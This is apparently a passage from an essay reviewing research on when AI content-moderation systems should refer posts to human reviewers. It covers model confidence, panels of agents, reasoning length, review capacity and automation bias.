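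However, Bisharat and colleagues also report that the model's confidence did not track human disagreement. Both results can be true, because lowering an overconfident model's confidence on every comment brings it closer to divided annotators on average without showing which comments divide them.

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) found a clearer failure of model confidence. He tested whether a cheap commercial moderation model's confidence could identify the quarter of 142,658 public comments on which people disagreed most. The AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The model's confidence was often highest on sarcastic and coded comments that divided raters. For example, it assigned a 96% probability of toxicity to a comment sarcastically thanking someone for demonstrating their "lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of raters called the comment toxic.

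Yadav found a better signal by asking the same model narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. People were more likely to disagree when several answers were uncertain, and the AUROC rose to 0.75. Questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person are relevant to ironic extremist content, but they did little better than chance, at 0.52. The method that reached 0.75 also fell to 0.52 on a collection of hate speech from other platforms. A platform would therefore have to test such a signal on its own disputed posts before relying on it.

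### Asking again, or asking other models

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and refer the post if the answers vary, but this misses posts that the model consistently gets wrong. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared models with five trained annotators on 10,753 tweets. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 94% of the tweets where the annotators were unanimous and on 60% of those where they split three to two. Even on the split tweets, the models tested for consistency mostly repeated their answers, so a platform relying only on this method would have decided many of those cases without a human reviewer.

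Different models may disagree about a post that a single model judges consistently. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree more often on texts that people also disagree about, so disagreement between models is a promising sign that a post needs a human reviewer. This works best if the models make different mistakes. If five models were each wrong about 20% of posts, independently, all five would be wrong about the same post only about once in 3,000 ($0.2^5 = 0.00032$), so a unanimous answer would very likely be right.

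But language models learn from much of the same text. Common ways of combining annotators' votes assume that annotators make independent errors, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a paper on checking company accounts, warns that shared training data breaks this assumption. If a far-right group starts using a new compliment to mean migrants, all five models may miss the second meaning. They will then all call the post harmless, probably with high confidence, and repeat the mistake whenever the phrase appears. Their agreement then shows only that they lack the same information. Adding a sixth model with the same gap won't help, although one with access to recent posts from the group might.

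### The patterns in "Knowing When to Escalate"

When several AI agents vote on a post, their reasons may contain information that the votes leave out. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, built panels of five AI agents from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano. Each agent's prompt emphasised a different priority: preventing harm, considering context, following community norms, protecting free expression or applying the law. Each agent voted to keep or remove a post and explained why. Software then measured how similar the five explanations were.

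Wawer and Chudziak tested the panels on 1,000 items from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which preserves each annotator's ratings. The target was the quarter of items with the most disagreement among annotators. They used 200 other items to choose the thresholds and another 200 to train a classifier for comparison:

| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by one agent | 0.61 | 0.47 |
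| Agreement among ten answers from one agent | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Split in the panel's votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Variety of meanings in ten answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Differences between the panel's explanations | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Votes and explanations combined | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on human disagreement | 0.73 | 0.56 |

An AUROC of 0.72 means that a highly disputed item ranks above another item 72% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because referring every item to a reviewer would score about 0.40. Still, the combined signal did about as well as the trained classifier without being trained on examples of human disagreement. It also did better than differences in explanations alone when the researchers repeated the test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3.

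The combined signal sorts posts into four groups. Here "same verdict" means that at least four of the five agents agreed, and human disagreement runs from 0 to 1:

| Panel's verdicts and explanations | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, different explanations | 197 | 0.34 |
| Same verdict, similar explanations | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different verdicts, different explanations | 635 | 0.73 |
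| Different verdicts, similar explanations | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about posts where the agents identified similar things but reached different verdicts. One such post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The agents focused on harm and community norms favored removing it, while those focused on free expression and law favored keeping it. They may have weighed the same considerations differently, which is a good reason to involve a person. But the post didn't say who "these people" were, so the disagreement could also have come from missing context.

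The panels fell short of four-to-one agreement on 762 of the 1,000 items, so a platform that referred every such split would need a great many reviewers. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when the agents agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed more about those posts than about posts where the agents agreed for different reasons. The similar-reasons group had only 41 posts, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason for caution before automating those decisions.

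Wawer and Chudziak stress that annotator disagreement is only a proxy for review priority, not a direct measure of a post's ambiguity, since it can also come from missing context or careless labelling. They didn't test whether professional moderators made better decisions with the signal. Because every agent in a panel ran on the same model, the agents could still agree unanimously on a post containing a code that model didn't know.

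### Learning to predict disputes and mistakes

A model can also learn from past disagreements. Lu, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B to answer, explain what people might dispute and state a matching level of confidence (*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, 2026). On sarcastic conversations, the correlation between its probabilities and the annotators' split rose from 0.34 to 0.70.

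The improvement didn't carry over well. A model trained in the same way on offensive posts had a correlation of only 0.35 when tested on sarcasm, and one trained on positive and negative emotions reached 0.36. To train such a system, a platform would probably need many people to interpret actual extremist jokes, and would need new interpretations as the jokes changed.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when the moderation model would be wrong, regardless of whether people disagreed. The second model combined several measures of confidence with two special answers the moderation model could give: that the evidence was inconclusive, perhaps because a transcript was missing, or that the policy didn't clearly cover the case. The researchers propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using the second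 kind to improve the policy.

With GPT-4o mini, this method referred 148 of about 900 text judgements to people, while the best simple confidence measure referred 331. The estimated cost of reviews and mistakes was $38 with this method and $132 with the simple measure. Having no human review would have cost $127, slightly less than using the simple measure. The method also saved money on videos for some models, but not for others, such as Qwen3 14B.

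These savings depend on generous assumptions. The researchers, most of whom work at the moderation company Zefr, estimated the cost of a mistake from lost customers, not from harm to the people a post targets. They also assumed that reviewers catch every mistake sent to them. The predictor learned from mistakes that people had already identified, so it can't be expected to recognise a new code that everyone misses.

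### How long a model reasons

Some models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the length of this reasoning may show which posts are hard to judge. Davidson had people choose which of two simulated posts was more likely to break a policy, then gave nearly 30,000 of the same pairs to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All three models reasoned longer about pairs that people took longer to judge. An increase of one standard deviation in the length of a model's reasoning was associated with just over one extra second of human decision time.

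The effect was clearest when both posts in a pair used the same slur or neither used one. People took about 4.5 seconds longer to decide on these pairs (the median decision took 11.2 seconds), and the models also did much more reasoning. Davidson suggests that platforms could flag posts for human review when a model's reasoning is long.

That seems worth trying, but his task was to compare two posts, and a platform usually has to judge one at a time. Two posts with the same slur can be hard to rank even if both obviously break the rules. The simulated posts also contained no hidden codes. If a model doesn't detect a second meaning, nothing prompts it to reason for long, so it could give a short, confident answer to a post that uses a new code.

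More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at expressing doubt, either. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers made models worse at predicting disagreement among annotators. Simple step-by-step prompting helped models without that training, but Bachar and colleagues found that it inflated models' confidence in moderation. A platform might therefore do better to measure how long a model reasons than to rely on its stated confidence.

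### Which posts to review first

Reviewing a less disputed post can prevent more harm than reviewing the most disputed one. Following Yadav, suppose a missed violation does 5 units of harm, a wrong removal does 1, and a review counts as 0.5. If a post has a 50% chance of breaking the rules, removing it does 0.5 units of expected harm, so a review saves nothing. If the chance is one in six, removing the post and leaving it up each do about 0.83 units of expected harm, so a review saves 0.33. Under these assumptions, reviewers should start with posts whose chance of breaking the rules is near one in six rather than 50%.

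This calculation assumes that reviewers find the right answer and that the share of people who call a post toxic can serve as the probability of a violation. Yadav acknowledges that the second assumption is a choice. A platform might also want a person to decide the most disputed posts because people disagree about them, even if the review saves nothing by this measure.

Reviewers' time limits what any signal can achieve. Suppose a system flags 100,000 posts for removal in a day, 10,000 of them wrongly, and the platform has enough reviewers for 5,000. It removes the rest automatically. The table shows how many mistakes remain if reviewers are always right, and if they judge 80% of posts correctly:

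| How the signal ranks posts | Wrong flags among the 5,000 | Mistakes left, perfect reviewers | Mistakes left, 80% accurate reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Well | 2,500 | 7,500 | 8,500 |
| At random | 500 | 9,500 | 10,500 |
| Badly | 100 | 9,900 | 10,900 |

With a good signal, the 80% accurate reviewers rescue 2,000 permitted posts and wrongly restore 500 violating ones, so there are 1,500 fewer mistakes. With a bad signal, they rescue only 80 and wrongly restore 980. The platform ends up with 900 more mistakes than if it had reviewed nothing. In general, if a share $e$ of the referred posts are wrong flags and reviewers are right with probability $r$, reviewing $N$ posts reduces the number of mistakes by

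$$N(e + r - 1).$$

Review therefore helps only if reviewers make fewer mistakes on the referred posts than the system does. Reviewers who know the community may make far fewer mistakes on ironic posts, but reviewers who don't may make just as many as the system or more. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, although restoring a threat may do far more harm than removing a joke.

Even a perfect signal leaves half of the mistakes in this example, and the 100,000 flagged posts include none that the system missed. A platform could set aside some reviews for unflagged posts, but if one in 1,000 of those breaks the rules, 1,000 random checks would find about one violation. User reports and specialists who follow extremist groups are more promising for finding new codes.

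### What the reviewer adds

A human reviewer, like a model, needs context to judge an ambiguous caption, and also needs enough time to read that context. If the platform can give the model the same context, it should check whether the model still does worse than a reviewer before paying for one.

Knowledge of the community is harder to supply. Someone who has followed the German YouTuber's fans may recognise a phrase that isn't in any published glossary, or notice that a regular member is mocking the others. A general reviewer in another country may know less than the model. Sending every uncertain post to the same queue would waste the specialists' knowledge, so the platform also has to match posts with reviewers who know the community.

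People can also take responsibility for a decision. Yadav treats referral as a transfer of authority that doesn't necessarily reveal the objective truth. In a case like the "Slavic Army" post, a reviewer can explain which meaning they gave more weight and why, and a more senior person can overrule them. This accountability matters even if a model would have made the same decision, but it means little if reviewers have only a few seconds per post or no power to disagree with the system.

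Reviewers may also defer to the machine, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* warns that a radiologist shown a 90% confidence score may follow up less carefully, and that a moderator may take irreversible action on a 99% toxicity score. These examples illustrate the risk but don't measure how often moderators defer.

Even partial deference could be costly. Suppose the model is right about 60% of referred posts and reviewers working alone are right about 80%. If they accept the model's suggestion without checking half of the time, and judge the other posts as well as before, their accuracy falls to 70%:

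$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7.$$

Human review has lost half of its benefit. If the platform trains its next model on those decisions, the training data will include some of the old model's mistakes, labelled as human judgements. A model's explanation could make this worse if it sounds plausible but gets the joke wrong, as some of the models' explanations of memes did.

A platform could measure how much reviewers defer to the model by hiding its verdict from a random half of them and comparing the two groups' decisions. The test should include coded posts that the model misclassifies with high confidence, because deferring to it does the most harm on those posts. In everyday work, reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the model's, though they would then review fewer posts in the same time.
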